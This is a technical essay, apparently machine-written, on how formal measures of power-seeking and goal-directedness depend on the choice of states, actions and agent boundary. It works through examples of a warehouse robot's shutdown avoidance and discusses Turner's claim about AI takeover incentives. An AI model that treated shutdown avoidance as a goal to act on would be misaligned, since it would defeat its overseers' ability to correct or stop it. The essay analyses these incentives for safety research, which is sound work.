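# How formal measures of agency and power-seeking depend on the way a system is described

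## The formal criteria and the choices they need

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system behaves as though it were pursuing a goal. Power-seeking is the tendency to take actions that leave a system better able to achieve a wide range of goals. Arguments about the risks of advanced AI rely heavily on both ideas, and researchers have defined both mathematically. Those definitions apply to a model of a system, and whoever builds the model must choose its states, its actions, a time horizon, a level of detail, and a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Together these choices make up a representation of the system. Two people can represent the same system differently and sometimes reach different conclusions about its goal-directedness or power-seeking.

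Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a junction at the end of its shift. If it goes down the ramp, it parks in a storage room, where a worker switches it off for good. If it turns right, it keeps running and settles into one of three permanent jobs: sorting, packing or patrolling. Two analysts, Anna and Ben, want to know whether a robot in this position tends to avoid shutdown. Both model the three jobs as separate final states. Anna adds one final state for "switched off", while Ben adds five, because the storage room has five bays and the robot picks which one to park in. Both then apply a theorem from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021). Roughly, it states that for most goals, an agent that cares mainly about the long run does best by taking the branch that leads to the larger set of final outcomes. Anna concludes that the robot tends to avoid shutdown,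 because her model has three job states and one switched-off state, while Ben concludes that it tends to head for shutdown, because his has five switched-off states and only three job states.

Anna and Ben have both applied the theorem correctly, and both of their models are accurate about what the robot can do, yet they still disagree. This is more awkward than the familiar problem of inaccurate models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an incentive to do something as a means to an end is conditional on a model, because an action that looks useful in an inaccurate model may fail in practice.

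Ben's model may well be silly, because nobody cares which bay a dead robot sits in. But that is a judgment about which goals deserve attention, and the theorem gives no basis for it.

### Markov decision processes

Most of the models are Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. ("Markov" means that how the system reached its current state makes no difference to what happens next.) An MDP usually also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. If the reward function is left unspecified, the model is called a rewardless MDP. Turner and colleagues use rewardless MDPs with finitely many states and actions to study what is optimal across many different reward functions.

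A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Comparing policies requires adding up their rewards over time, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γ to the power t, where the discount rate γ is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step ahead counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps ahead counts a quarter as much. When γ is near 0, only the next step affects the choice, and when γ is near 1, long-run rewards dominate. The value of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

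In a terminal state, every action leads back to that same state, so an agent that enters it stays there and collects the same reward at every later step. Modellers often represent shutdown this way, as Anna does here.

The value of a policy depends only on how often it visits each state, weighted by the discount, and on the reward attached to each state. A goal can therefore only distinguish between outcomes that the model represents as different states. Ben's model has many reward functions that give bay 2 a higher reward than bay 4, but Anna's has none, because her model doesn't include either bay. The choice of states thus determines which goals exist in a model, and so which goals a claim about "most goals" covers.

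*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), calls the choice of how to represent states and actions "at present more art than science". The choice matters there because it can strongly affect how well a system learns. An engineer can try two encodings and keep the one that makes the system learn faster, but someone computing whether a robot tends to avoid shutdown has no comparable score for choosing between representations.

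### The fork

Anna's model, stripped to its skeleton, has six states:

```
start --down---> OFF
start --right--> corridor ----> A
                          ----> B
                          ----> C
```

OFF, A, B and C are terminal. This fork is small enough to work out by hand.

If we don't know the robot's goal, we can ask how likely it is that going right is the best move. Turner and colleagues call this the action's optimality probability. It is defined for a given state, discount rate and probability distribution over reward functions. It is the probability that a reward function drawn from that distribution has at least one optimal policy that takes the action in that state. Tied actions all count as optimal, so two actions can each have optimality probability 1.

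Suppose each of the six states gets its reward independently, from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. This is an example of IID reward (independent and identically distributed across states). Write M for the highest of the three rewards at A, B and C. Both routes start with the reward at the start state, which cancels. After that:

- going down is worth γ/(1 − γ) times the reward at OFF;
- going right is worth γ times the reward at the corridor, plus γ²/(1 − γ) times M.

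As γ approaches 1, the terms with 1 − γ underneath grow without limit and the single visit to the corridor stops mattering. Going right is then optimal exactly when M exceeds the reward at OFF. Four independent draws from the same distribution are equally likely to be the largest, so OFF has the top reward with probability 1/4. The optimality probability of "down" is 1/4 and that of "right" is 3/4. (With γ near 0 the robot would only compare OFF with the corridor, and each action would have probability 1/2.)

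Optimality probability is about actions. To say how much power a state gives, Turner and colleagues start from a philosophical account on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and turn it into an average. Write R(s) for the reward at state s, and V(s, γ) for the optimal value at s under that reward function: the best discounted sum that any policy can get starting there. Then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions, of [V(s, γ) − R(s)].

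V(s, γ) measures how well an agent could do at one particular goal from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being at s, which the agent can't control. Averaging over reward functions gives a measure of how well the agent could do at goals in general. The weights on all future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without bound as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ divides by that sum, which turns the total into an average reward per step and keeps POWER between 0 and 1 when rewards are in that range.

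In the fork, an agent at OFF gets the same reward r forever, so V is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives back r, whose average is 1/2. An agent at the corridor goes to the best of A, B and C and stays there, so the same steps give M, the highest of the three rewards. The highest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), so M averages 3/4. POWER is therefore 1/2 after "down" and 3/4 after "right" at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

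An action seeks more POWER than another when the state it leads to has at least as much POWER on average. This definition only compares actions, so it ranks "right" above "down" here but doesn't determine whether "right" is power-seeking in itself.

The probability that "right" is optimal and POWER at the corridor are both 3/4, but they measure different things. They coincide because the rewards are uniformly distributed. If we square every reward, their order stays the same, so "right" is still optimal with probability 3/4 when γ is near 1. But POWER drops to 1/3 at OFF and 3/5 at the corridor.

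The two measures can rank actions in opposite orders. Turner and colleagues give a small environment with uniform IID reward where, in the limit as γ approaches 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, against 2/3 for the second, because the state with more POWER is a detour for most goals. It therefore takes a theorem to infer that an action seeks power from the fact that it is optimal for most goals, or the reverse.

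POWER also depends on how often the agent can occupy the states it can reach, not just on how many there are. In another of their examples, the agent can either stay put or visit one neighbouring state, from which it must come straight back. Under uniform IID reward, POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1. If the agent could stay at the neighbour, POWER would be 2/3. The agent can reach the same number of states in both cases, but when it must come back, it can collect a better neighbour's reward only every other step.

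Finally, POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues raise this problem and define a variant that replaces optimal policies with the policies an agent actually knows. Under that variant, a state with two easily reached outcomes can score higher than a state with three, if two of those three each require picking one particular action from an astronomical number. This makes no difference for the fork, where the robot can easily find its way to A, B or C. It might matter for a real system, and Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal.

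### What "most reward functions" means

These results all use one distribution over rewards, and a sceptic can always propose another. For example, if every reward function in the distribution gives 1 to OFF and 0 to everything else, then "down" is optimal with probability 1 and OFF has the highest possible POWER. So the claim that the robot tends to avoid shutdown seems to depend entirely on prior beliefs about its goal.

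Turner and colleagues reply using orbits. Permuting a reward function keeps the same list of numbers but changes which state gets which number. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all versions produced this way. A distribution over reward functions can be permuted in the same way, so it has an orbit too. Which of two actions is better, or which of two states has more POWER, can vary across the members of an orbit. A comparison holds for most reward functions when, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many members as its reverse is, with ties left out.

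Try the sceptic's reward function in the fork, with γ close to 1. It has a single 1 to hand out among six states, so its orbit has six members:

| State with the reward of 1 | Vote |
|---|---|
| OFF | down |
| A, B or C | right (three votes) |
| corridor | right |
| start | abstains |

The sceptic's own reward function is the only one of the six that favours shutdown.

In a richer case, the six states have six different rewards, which can be arranged in 720 ways. When γ is close enough to 1, the optimal action depends only on which of the four terminal states has the highest reward. That state is OFF in 180 arrangements, and "right" is optimal in the other 540, whatever the six rewards are.

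In general, suppose some arrangement of rewards makes "down" strictly better in the long run. If we swap the rewards at OFF and A, the reward that made OFF attractive is now at A, so "right" is strictly better. Different arrangements stay different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements make "right" strictly better as make "down" strictly better. The argument works because the outcomes on the right contain a copy of the outcomes on the left, plus others.

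When reward is IID across states, permuting the states leaves the reward distribution unchanged, because every state has the same distribution. The orbit therefore has only one member, and a claim about "most" of the orbit reduces to a single comparison of the kind worked out above.

I would put the appeal of the definition like this, if a formal paper allowed it: nobody has to defend a particular prior.

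The drawback is that every arrangement of rewards counts equally, however strange it is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements in an orbit are more likely in practice than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Each vote also covers only one pair of states. The arrangements that rank a first state above a second need not be the ones that rank the second above a third, so a chain of "most" comparisons doesn't guarantee that most arrangements agree with the whole chain. The swap argument also can't compare some pairs, because it needs one set of outcomes to contain a copy of the other. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which builds a separate formal framework for the same question, suggests that this limit isn't specific to the swap argument. It proves that in many situations no notion of power that could serve as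 a convergent instrumental goal (a means that is useful for a wide range of ends) will rank an agent's options at all.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the framework as an "Orbital Markov Model" to stress that "most" means most permutations, and argues that the theorem does not justify a further thesis, which the paper labels Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Orbits remove the need for Anna and Ben to agree on a prior over rewards, but they still have to agree on a list of states before they can permute rewards among them. Anna's list has four terminal states and Ben's has eight. With Ben's list, the highest terminal reward is in one of his five bays in 5/8 of the permutations.

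### Goal-directedness scores

Optimality probability and POWER describe what would be optimal for goals in general in a given environment, and they don't require observing the robot. A goal-directedness score instead starts with the robot's behaviour and measures how well a goal accounts for it.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at either the left end or the right end. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, someone who assumes that it wants the cheese predicts its every move, while someone who assumes that it moves at random is right half the time. Informally, MEG is the gap in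 accuracy between the two predictions. A mouse that chooses its direction at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always goes to it, because its behaviour is just as hard to explain by chance.

To compute the score, an analyst must say which variable is the mouse's decision and which is the target variable, which is what the supposed goal is about. Here the target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues list dependence on this choice as a limitation of their method. So the problem is not limited to one theorem about shutdown, although some of the choices that matter for MEG are different.

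### Four ways to change a description

Two analysts who describe the same machine can differ in several ways, and it helps to keep four of them apart.

They can use different names. Renaming OFF to "state 17" changes none of the calculations above, as long as each reward stays with its state. Renaming is easy to confuse with permuting a reward function, which moves the rewards and leaves the states alone. Suppose the robot's only reward is at OFF. The robot still goes down the ramp if we swap the labels "OFF" and "A", but it turns right if we move the reward from OFF to A.

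Analysts can split a state into several that differ in some detail, or merge several into one. Ben splits OFF into five bays. Another analyst might merge sorting, packing and patrolling into a single state, "still running". For the same warehouse, with uniform IID reward and γ near 1, the probability that "right" is optimal is 3/4 in Anna's model, 3/8 in Ben's and 1/2 in the merged one.

They can disagree about what counts as an action or a time step. Suppose an analyst treats a whole trip as one action, so that the robot chooses directly among OFF, A, B and C at the start. Each action is then optimal with probability 1/4, so the chance that the best trip leaves the robot running is still 3/4. But there is no longer a single action, "right", that most reward functions prefer. An analyst who compares actions one against one will therefore report no tendency to avoid shutdown, while an analyst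 who adds up the probabilities of the three outcomes that leave the robot running will report the same tendency as Anna.

They can also draw the agent's boundary in different places. Suppose the robot has a planner that issues commands and a safety module that replaces every "right" at the end of a shift with "down". If the agent is the planner alone, the module belongs to the environment. Both commands then lead to OFF, so each is optimal under every reward function. If the agent is the planner and the module together, its actions are wheel movements. The wheels can turn right, so the figure is again Anna's 3/4, even though the robot as built will never make that turn. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, hold that any measurement of agency is relative to such commitments, which they call a reference frame.

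A single engineering decision can involve more than one of these changes. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that one can often treat a pre-processing step as part of either the agent or the environment, and that optimal values depend on this choice. Suppose the robot's software shrinks each camera image before the planner receives it. The states are full images if the shrinking happens inside the agent, and small images if it happens in the environment. In the second case, any full images that shrink to the same small image become a single state. Moving the boundary this way therefore also merges states, and it may merge Ben's five bays.

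## Splitting and merging states

Anna and Ben disagree because the theorem they apply compares sets of final outcomes by size, and Ben's five bays outnumber the three jobs. The full statement of the theorem shows which changes to a list of states can reverse a conclusion.

### The swap behind the theorem

An agent that cares only about the long run maximises its average reward per step. For a given reward function, this average depends only on the fraction of its time the agent ends up spending in each state. Turner and colleagues call a list of these fractions a recurrent state distribution, or RSD. The robot at the fork can reach four RSDs, because it can end up spending all its time at OFF, A, B or C. A robot that shuttled forever between two rooms would have an RSD with 1/2 on each room.

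Their Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs, D and D′, that an agent can reach from the same state. It has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′. This means that we can pair off some of the states so that swapping the two states in each pair turns every RSD in D′ into an RSD in D.
- Any other RSD that is the single best one for some reward function has no states in common with the RSDs in D or D′.

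If both conditions hold, at least as many members of every orbit favour D as favour D′. A member favours whichever set it gives the higher probability of containing an optimal RSD. If D also has an RSD outside the copy, and that RSD is uniquely optimal for some reward function, then the claim is false with D and D′ swapped.

The proof extends the swap used for the fork. Suppose that under some reward function, an RSD in D′ is optimal and none in D is. Swapping the rewards within each pair of states means that the copy inside D earns what D′ used to earn, and D′ earns what the copy used to earn, which was less. By the second condition, RSDs outside both sets contain none of the swapped states, so they earn the same as before, which is no more than the copy now earns. Another RSD in D may now earn more than the copy, but it is also in D, so the new reward function favours D either way. As in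 the fork, different reward functions stay different after the swap, so within an orbit, each reward function that favours D′ has its own partner that favours D.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state. If an agent can reach at least two states in which it can stay forever, then for most reward functions, ending up somewhere other than the first is optimal at least as often as staying in the first forever. D′ contains only the RSD for staying in the first state, D contains every other reachable RSD, and the swap exchanges the two states. No RSD is left over, so the second condition holds. If the agent can reach a third such state, the reverse claim is false.

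An agent can't leave a terminal state, so the only way to end up elsewhere is never to enter it. Turner and colleagues use this fact to get from the corollary to shutdown avoidance. A robot that tends not to idle forever in the middle of a room might still pass through there, but it can avoid ending up at OFF only by never entering that state.

The corollary applies to A just as it applies to OFF, so most reward functions also steer Anna's robot away from a lifetime of sorting. Shutdown stands out in her model only because OFF is the one outcome on its side of the fork.

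Renaming the states doesn't change the counts behind either result, but splitting a state does. With a single OFF state, the set {A, B, C} contains a copy of {OFF}, so the theorem favours the jobs. With three bays, each side contains a copy of the other, and the result is a tie. With Ben's five, the bays contain a copy of the jobs with two left over, so the theorem favours shutdown. The corollary still holds in Ben's model, but only for one bay at a time. For example, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than bay 4, but that includes the other four bays.

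A well-known example in the paper contains a split like Ben's. Turner and colleagues consider a moment in the video game Pac-Man when moving left means running into a ghost. Moving left leads to one "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of RSDs, so most reward functions favour not moving left. But the "game over" state shows the final configuration of the game, so dying elsewhere in the maze leads to a different terminal state. Some of the outcomes that count in favour of surviving the next move may therefore be later deaths. This is consistent with the paper's conclusion that average-optimal policies tend to avoid dying *immediately*.

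### Chosen bays and assigned bays

The effect of splitting a state depends on whether the agent controls which copy it reaches. Suppose OFF is split into m bays, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and γ is near 1. In Ben's model, the ramp leads to the entrance of the storage room, where the robot picks a bay. In the long run, the robot compares the highest of the m bay rewards with the highest of three others. Each of these rewards is equally likely to be the highest, so "down" is optimal with probability m/(m + 3). For a thousand bays, that is 99.7%.

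Now suppose that a dispatcher assigns the bays at random. "Down" is then worth the average of m rewards, and it is optimal when that average exceeds all three of the rewards at A, B and C. Three uniform draws all fall below a number x with probability x³, so we need the average value of x³, where x is the mean of m uniform draws. The distribution of x is symmetric around 1/2 with variance 1/(12m), which gives

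(1/2)³ + 3 × (1/2) × 1/(12m) = 1/8 + 1/(8m).

With one bay, the probability is 25%, as it should be. With five bays it is 15%, and it falls towards 12.5% as more bays are added. It falls because the average of many rewards is rarely extreme, and beating the best of three usually takes a high reward.

So the same five bays make shutdown more attractive or less attractive than Anna's single OFF, depending on who picks the bay. POWER behaves differently again:

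| Model of shutdown | "Down" is optimal | POWER after "down" | POWER after "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| one OFF state | 25% | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| five bays, robot picks | 62.5% | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| five bays, random | 15% | 1/2 | 3/4 |

When the dispatcher picks, the split leaves POWER after "down" at 1/2, because averaging five uniform rewards doesn't change their expected value. The same split lowers optimality probability by ten percentage points.

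The theorem doesn't apply to the random case. Going down now gives a single RSD spread evenly over five bays, and no swapping of states can turn that into an RSD concentrated on one job, or the reverse. A better theorem couldn't settle the comparison either, because neither action is favoured in every orbit. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to a single terminal state and 0 to everything else. If the 1 is in any of the five bays, "down" earns 1/5 per step on average and "right" earns nothing, so five arrangements favour "down" and three favour "right". But under uniform IID reward "right" is optimal 85% of the time, so other orbits must favour "right".

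Some splits don't change how likely shutdown is to be optimal. Suppose the robot can set the warehouse thermostat to one of k temperatures before it settles anywhere, and the setting then stays fixed. Each of Anna's four final states becomes k states, and the probability that "down" is optimal is k/(4k), which is still 1/4. If the thermostat instead drifts to a random setting, the four outcomes still have identically distributed values, so the probability is also 1/4. POWER goes up when the robot controls the thermostat (with two settings it is 2/3 after "down" and 6/7 after "right"), but it is still higher after "right". Adding detail changes the comparison between shutdown and work when it multiplies the outcomes on one side more than on the other.

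Other measures that count options also depend on how states are split. Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions determine what it later observes. Turner and colleagues, who compare it with POWER, quote a result for worlds that are discrete and have no randomness: to find an agent's empowerment there, we count the different sensor readings it can bring about and take the logarithm. After "down", the robot's empowerment is 0 bits if OFF is a single state, and about 2.3 bits if OFF is split into five bays that the robot can choose and tell apart. The three jobs give about 1.6 bits.

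### A log of the robot's actions

Ofer, a commenter in online discussions of the theorem, gave a less contrived reason to split a state than parking bays. He imagined a student who writes up everything she does on a blog that nobody reads. If the contents of the blog are part of the state, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state, and the states form a tree with the same number of branches at every point. Ofer claimed that POWER is then equal in all states under IID reward.

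In a small example, a robot makes three choices in a row, each between two buttons. At the first choice, one button switches it off permanently and the other sends it to work. If it works, the next two choices take it to one of four permanent posts. If it is off, the buttons do nothing.

Without a log there are five final states, OFF and the four posts, and shutdown is optimal with probability 1/5 under IID reward with γ near 1. A log that records all three button presses, including those after shutdown, splits OFF into four final states, because the two presses after shutdown can go four ways. The four posts are not split, since each is reached by only one sequence of presses. Shutdown is then optimal with probability 4/8, or 1/2. If the log stops at shutdown, OFF has only one possible log, and the probability is 1/5 again.

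Ofer's claim about POWER needs a correction. With uniform reward and γ near 1, a state from which the robot can reach n final states has POWER n/(n + 1). In the fully logged tree that is 8/9 at the start, 4/5 after one press, 2/3 after two and 1/2 at the end, so POWER isn't equal everywhere. It is equal between states at the same depth, at every discount rate, because the branches ahead of them have the same shape. That is enough for his argument, since whichever button the robot presses, it moves to the same depth. Without the log, the first press leads to POWER 1/2 or 4/5. With it, both buttons lead to 4/5 and neither seeks more POWER than the other. (In an infinite tree every state has the same future ahead of it, so POWER really would be equal everywhere, but the theorems cover only finitely many states.)

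Turner, the paper's lead author, accepted that most goals favour no particular action in a model like this, but he objected to Ofer's log because it keeps recording an agent's choices after the agent is dead, which he called supernatural. A dead robot can't affect what a security camera records, so with a camera the usual reasons to avoid death still apply. He also argued that the sensors and actions engineers give a system determine its states, which would rule out a log that nobody built.

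Ofer had two answers. The first replaces the dead robot with one shut in a box, where it can move but can't influence anything outside. If the box is a tiny part of the world, this is practically equivalent to being dead, but the contents of the box still depend on what the robot does. The second is that no one has to install a log. If the laws governing an environment are deterministic and reversible, one can in principle work out the past from the present, so a state that lists the position of every atom already contains a complete record of the agent's actions. He made an exception for cases where several actions cause exactly the same change.

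That exception matters a great deal for shutdown. Reversible dynamics preserve differences between histories, but an action must first make a physical difference. When a switched-off robot's buttons are disconnected, all of its "actions" have the same effect, and the atoms hold no trace of which one it "took". OFF then has a single future, which gives 1/5 again. The boxed robot supports Ofer's position better, because its movements do leave traces. Under a fresh IID distribution over complete physical states, a robot locked in a box loses no power if its arms still work. This strange result comes from giving goals about the exact contents of the box the same weight as goals about everything else.

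### Carrying the rewards over

Turner had another reply, which doesn't depend on whether dead agents leave logs. The analyst can translate the original model's distribution over reward functions into the model with the log. Every translated reward function ignores the log, because the original model had none, so the probability that shutdown is optimal doesn't change.

This works for any split, and the reason is short. Let f be the function that sends each new state to the old state it came from, so that f(bay 4) = OFF. Assume the new model respects the old dynamics: the probability that an action leads from a new state s into the group of states that came from t is the same as the probability that it leads from f(s) to t in the old model. Now give each new state the reward of its old one, R′(s) = R(f(s)). Write V for the best value in the old model and V′ for the best value in the new one,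 with a subscript for the number of steps left. With no steps left, both are 0. If they agree with n steps left, then

V′ₙ₊₁(s) = R′(s) + γ × max over actions of the expected V′ₙ at the next state
= R(f(s)) + γ × max over actions of the expected Vₙ at the next old state
= Vₙ₊₁(f(s)).

The expectations are equal because V′ₙ has the same value throughout each group, and the probability of landing in each group is the same in both models. As n grows, these values approach the optimal ones. So for each reward function, the same actions are optimal in both models, and if we draw R at random and carry it over to the other model, every optimality probability stays the same. POWER also stays the same, since it is an average of V − R and neither term has changed.

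In the warehouse, f sends the storage room's entrance and all five bays to OFF. Ben draws one reward for OFF and gives it to all six states. "Down" is then optimal with probability 1/4, as in Anna's model, whether the robot or a dispatcher picks the bay. The probability rises to 5/8 only if Ben draws a new reward independently for each bay, because shutdown then has five chances at the highest reward instead of one.

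Orbits follow the same rule. If Ben permutes rewards among Anna's states and then carries them over to his model, each reward function favours the same option as it did in hers. If he carries a reward function over first and then permutes it among all his own states, some bays get a reward that belonged to a job while others keep the reward from OFF. Those reward functions have no counterpart in Anna's model. A claim about "most" permutations therefore covers a different set of goals when the list of states is longer.

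Anna can also get Ben's answer with her own states. With γ near 1, only the highest reward among the five bays matters, because the robot can choose any of them. So Anna can keep a single OFF state and draw its reward as the highest of five uniform draws, while each job still gets one draw. "Down" is then optimal with probability 5/8 in her model too. Either list of states can therefore give either answer, provided Anna and Ben don't insist on treating every state alike. Their disagreement is about how goals are distributed, and under a rule such as "IID across states", their choice of states determines that distribution.

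Carrying the distribution over makes different models agree, but the analyst still has to choose a model to start from. Suppose the analyst who merged the three jobs into "still running" draws one reward for that state and one for OFF, and carries both over to Anna's model. Sorting, packing and patrolling all get the same reward, and "down" is optimal with probability 1/2. Anna's own distribution instead draws three separate rewards for the running robot. Her 1/4 is more neutral than Ben's 5/8 only if there is reason to think that goals distinguish between jobs but not between bays. There is an obvious reason, but it comes from knowing what people build robots for. Another way to choose a distribution would be to weight reward functions by their simplicity, as Ofer proposed.

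### Merging states that behave alike

If the trouble comes from idle detail, the natural remedy is to remove the idle detail before counting anything. Computer scientists have a standard tool for this called bisimulation. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, give the definition for MDPs. A bisimulation sorts states into groups so that any two states in the same group satisfy two requirements:

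- for every action, they have the same immediate reward;
- for every action and every group, they have the same probability of moving into that group.

Two states are bisimilar if some such grouping puts them in the same group. The second requirement compares groups rather than individual states, so two bays can be bisimilar even though each leads only to itself.

The procedure for finding the coarsest grouping starts with all the states in one group and splits any group in which two members violate a requirement. Each split may create new violations, because states that used to lead into the same group may now lead into different ones, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes. For example, suppose the reward function carried over to Ben's model gives different rewards to start, corridor, OFF, A, B and C. The first pass separates the states by reward, leaving the entrance and the five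 bays together. Every action at any of these six states leads back into their group, so the procedure never splits them, and the result is Anna's model. The same procedure removes Ofer's log if the rewards don't depend on it. But if the reward function gives bay 2 more than bay 4, those two bays end up in different groups.

An MDP homomorphism is a more general mapping that can also match different actions. Suppose a warehouse has two mirror-image aisles, with the charging point to the left in one and to the right in the other. Bisimulation keeps the aisles separate because the same action has different consequences in each. A homomorphism can merge them by matching "left" in one aisle with "right" in the other. Researchers want such mappings because a smaller model takes less computation to solve, but its solution must still work in the original. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving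 State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls this property "optimal policy equivalence", meaning that a policy that is optimal in the merged model must remain optimal in the full one. The paper uses its own definition of a homomorphism, based on a linear relationship between value functions.

All of this assumes a particular reward function, but a claim about most goals doesn't specify one. If two states can be merged only when they are bisimilar under every reward function, no states ever merge, because some reward function always gives the two different rewards. Ben's bays would then stay separate. If the reward requirement is dropped instead, all states become bisimilar in any MDP where every action is available everywhere. When all the states are put in a single group, every action from each of them leads into that group with probability 1, so no two states violate the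 remaining requirement. Start, OFF, the corridor and the jobs are then all one state, and the robot has no choice left to analyse. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) notes that bisimulation was first defined for models without rewards, and calls adding them a minor modification, but in such an MDP only the reward requirement prevents all the states from merging. In a four-state example from Ferns and colleagues, only one state can have a positive reward, and if that reward is set to 0, all four are bisimilar.

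The original versions avoided this collapse because they had other information to distinguish states. For example, in a model of a vending machine, pressing "coffee" may be possible in one state and impossible in another. An analyst could similarly give the shutdown state OFF no available actions, or could label some states by hand. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) provides an algorithm that takes any initial grouping supplied by the analyst and finds its coarsest refinement in which states in the same group behave alike.

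Suppose the analyst starts Ben's model with two groups, the five bays as "off" and everything else as "running". The entrance separates first, since it is the only "running" state that leads straight to "off". Start separates next, because it can lead to the entrance. The corridor and the three jobs lead only to one another, so they stay together. Ben's eleven states have become four, and only two of them are final. Other initial groupings give other models, with these results under uniform IID reward and γ near 1:

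| Differences the analyst marks first | Final states after merging | Probability that "right" is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| none | everything is one state | no choice left |
| off or running | 1 off, 1 running | 1/2 |
| off, and each job | 1 off, 3 running | 3/4 |
| each bay and each job | 5 off, 3 running | 3/8 |

The table lists every answer so far for this warehouse with a robot that picks its own bay. Bisimulation is useful here because it finds everything that follows from the marked differences and removes the rest. It would stop someone from inflating the count by adding a log or a thousand bays that no marked difference depends on, but it can't determine which row to use.

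Exact bisimulation is also fragile. If two bays have rewards of 0.50 and 0.52, they don't merge, even though almost nothing hangs on the difference. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance d between states:

d(s, s′) = max over actions of [(1 − γ) × difference in reward + γ × distance between the next-state distributions].

The paper calls 1 − γ and γ the natural choice of weights, but its general definition allows others. The last term measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution over next states into the other, with d as the distance between states. Each bay leads only to itself, so for the two bays the equation becomes d = (1 − γ) × 0.02 + γ × d, which gives d = 0.02. An analyst can then merge states that are closer than some tolerance.

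The modeller must also choose the tolerance, and that choice doesn't always determine which states to merge. With rewards of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 and a tolerance of 0.05, the middle bay is close enough to merge with either neighbour, but the outer two are too far apart to merge with each other. If every reward is 0, every distance is 0, so all the states collapse into one here too.

A version of this collapse occurs in practice. Deep Bisimulation for Control trains a neural network to encode observations so that the distances between codes match bisimulation distances. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) shows that this method can fail when rewards are sparse or nearly constant. Early in training, most of the agent's trajectories earn about the same reward, so the network may group states that it should keep apart, and in the extreme it represents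 all of them as one point. Unlike in a rewardless MDP, informative rewards exist, but the agent hasn't found them yet. The network still has the same problem as the analyst who drops the reward requirement, because the data it has seen so far doesn't distinguish the states.

Researchers get around this by adding differences from another source. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong give the agent an extra reward where its predictions of the next state are wrong, which also encourages it to explore. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the difference in actual reward with a difference in predicted reward, and proves that the states with zero reward then keep a positive expected spread. The proof assumes that the predicted reward equals the true reward plus random error, so where the true reward is 0, only the error distinguishes the states. That may be a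 good way to keep a network trainable, but a robot's tendency to avoid shutdown shouldn't depend on random error.

A more promising source is what the agent can control. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also train their network to infer the agent's action from the states before and after it. This encourages the network to retain details that the agent's actions affect, and needs no reward. They use it to improve learning, but an analyst could adopt the same idea as a rule for marking differences, keeping a detail if it reveals what the agent did. The rule would merge the bays when a dispatcher assigns them at random, since the bay then reveals nothing about the robot's choices. When the robot picks its own bay, the rule would keep all five, and a fresh IID distribution would give Ben's verdict. The rule would also keep Ofer's log of a dead robot's button presses, because the log is a complete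 record of the agent's actions.

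## What the goals are defined over and how they are weighted

Turner (2022) predicts in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. To assess this claim, we need to know what an objective can be about. All the goals so far have been rewards on states. But a robot's goal might concern only a few features of a state, such as the robot's location and charge, or it might concern everything the robot ever sees, or everything it ever does. "Most goals" refers to a different collection in each case, and what most goals imply about shutdown can differ between collections, even under the same model of the warehouse.

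### States, observations and actions

An example from Turner shows how large the differences can be. An agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam and chooses one pixel to flip at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning that it can keep choosing pixels but its choices no longer affect the image. After any other first move, it stays in control. The question is whether most goals favour staying in control.

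Take a small version with four pixels and four steps, and draw an independent uniform value for each thing that a goal can distinguish.

If goals concern only the final image, dying leads to one outcome and surviving leads to eight, so dying is best with probability 1/9. Surviving leads to only eight of the sixteen possible images because an even number of flips always leaves an even number of pixels changed.

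If goals are defined over the observation history, meaning the whole sequence of images, dying still leads to one outcome. A surviving agent has three safe first moves and then four choices at each of three steps, and every sequence of choices produces a different sequence of images. Surviving can therefore lead to 192 outcomes, so dying is best with probability 1/193.

An action-observation history also includes the agent's choices. A dead agent still chooses three more pixels, which it can do in 64 ways. The images are the same each time, but a goal can now assign different values to the 64 cases. Every first move leads to 64 histories, so each move is best with probability 1/4, and there is no longer a tendency to survive.

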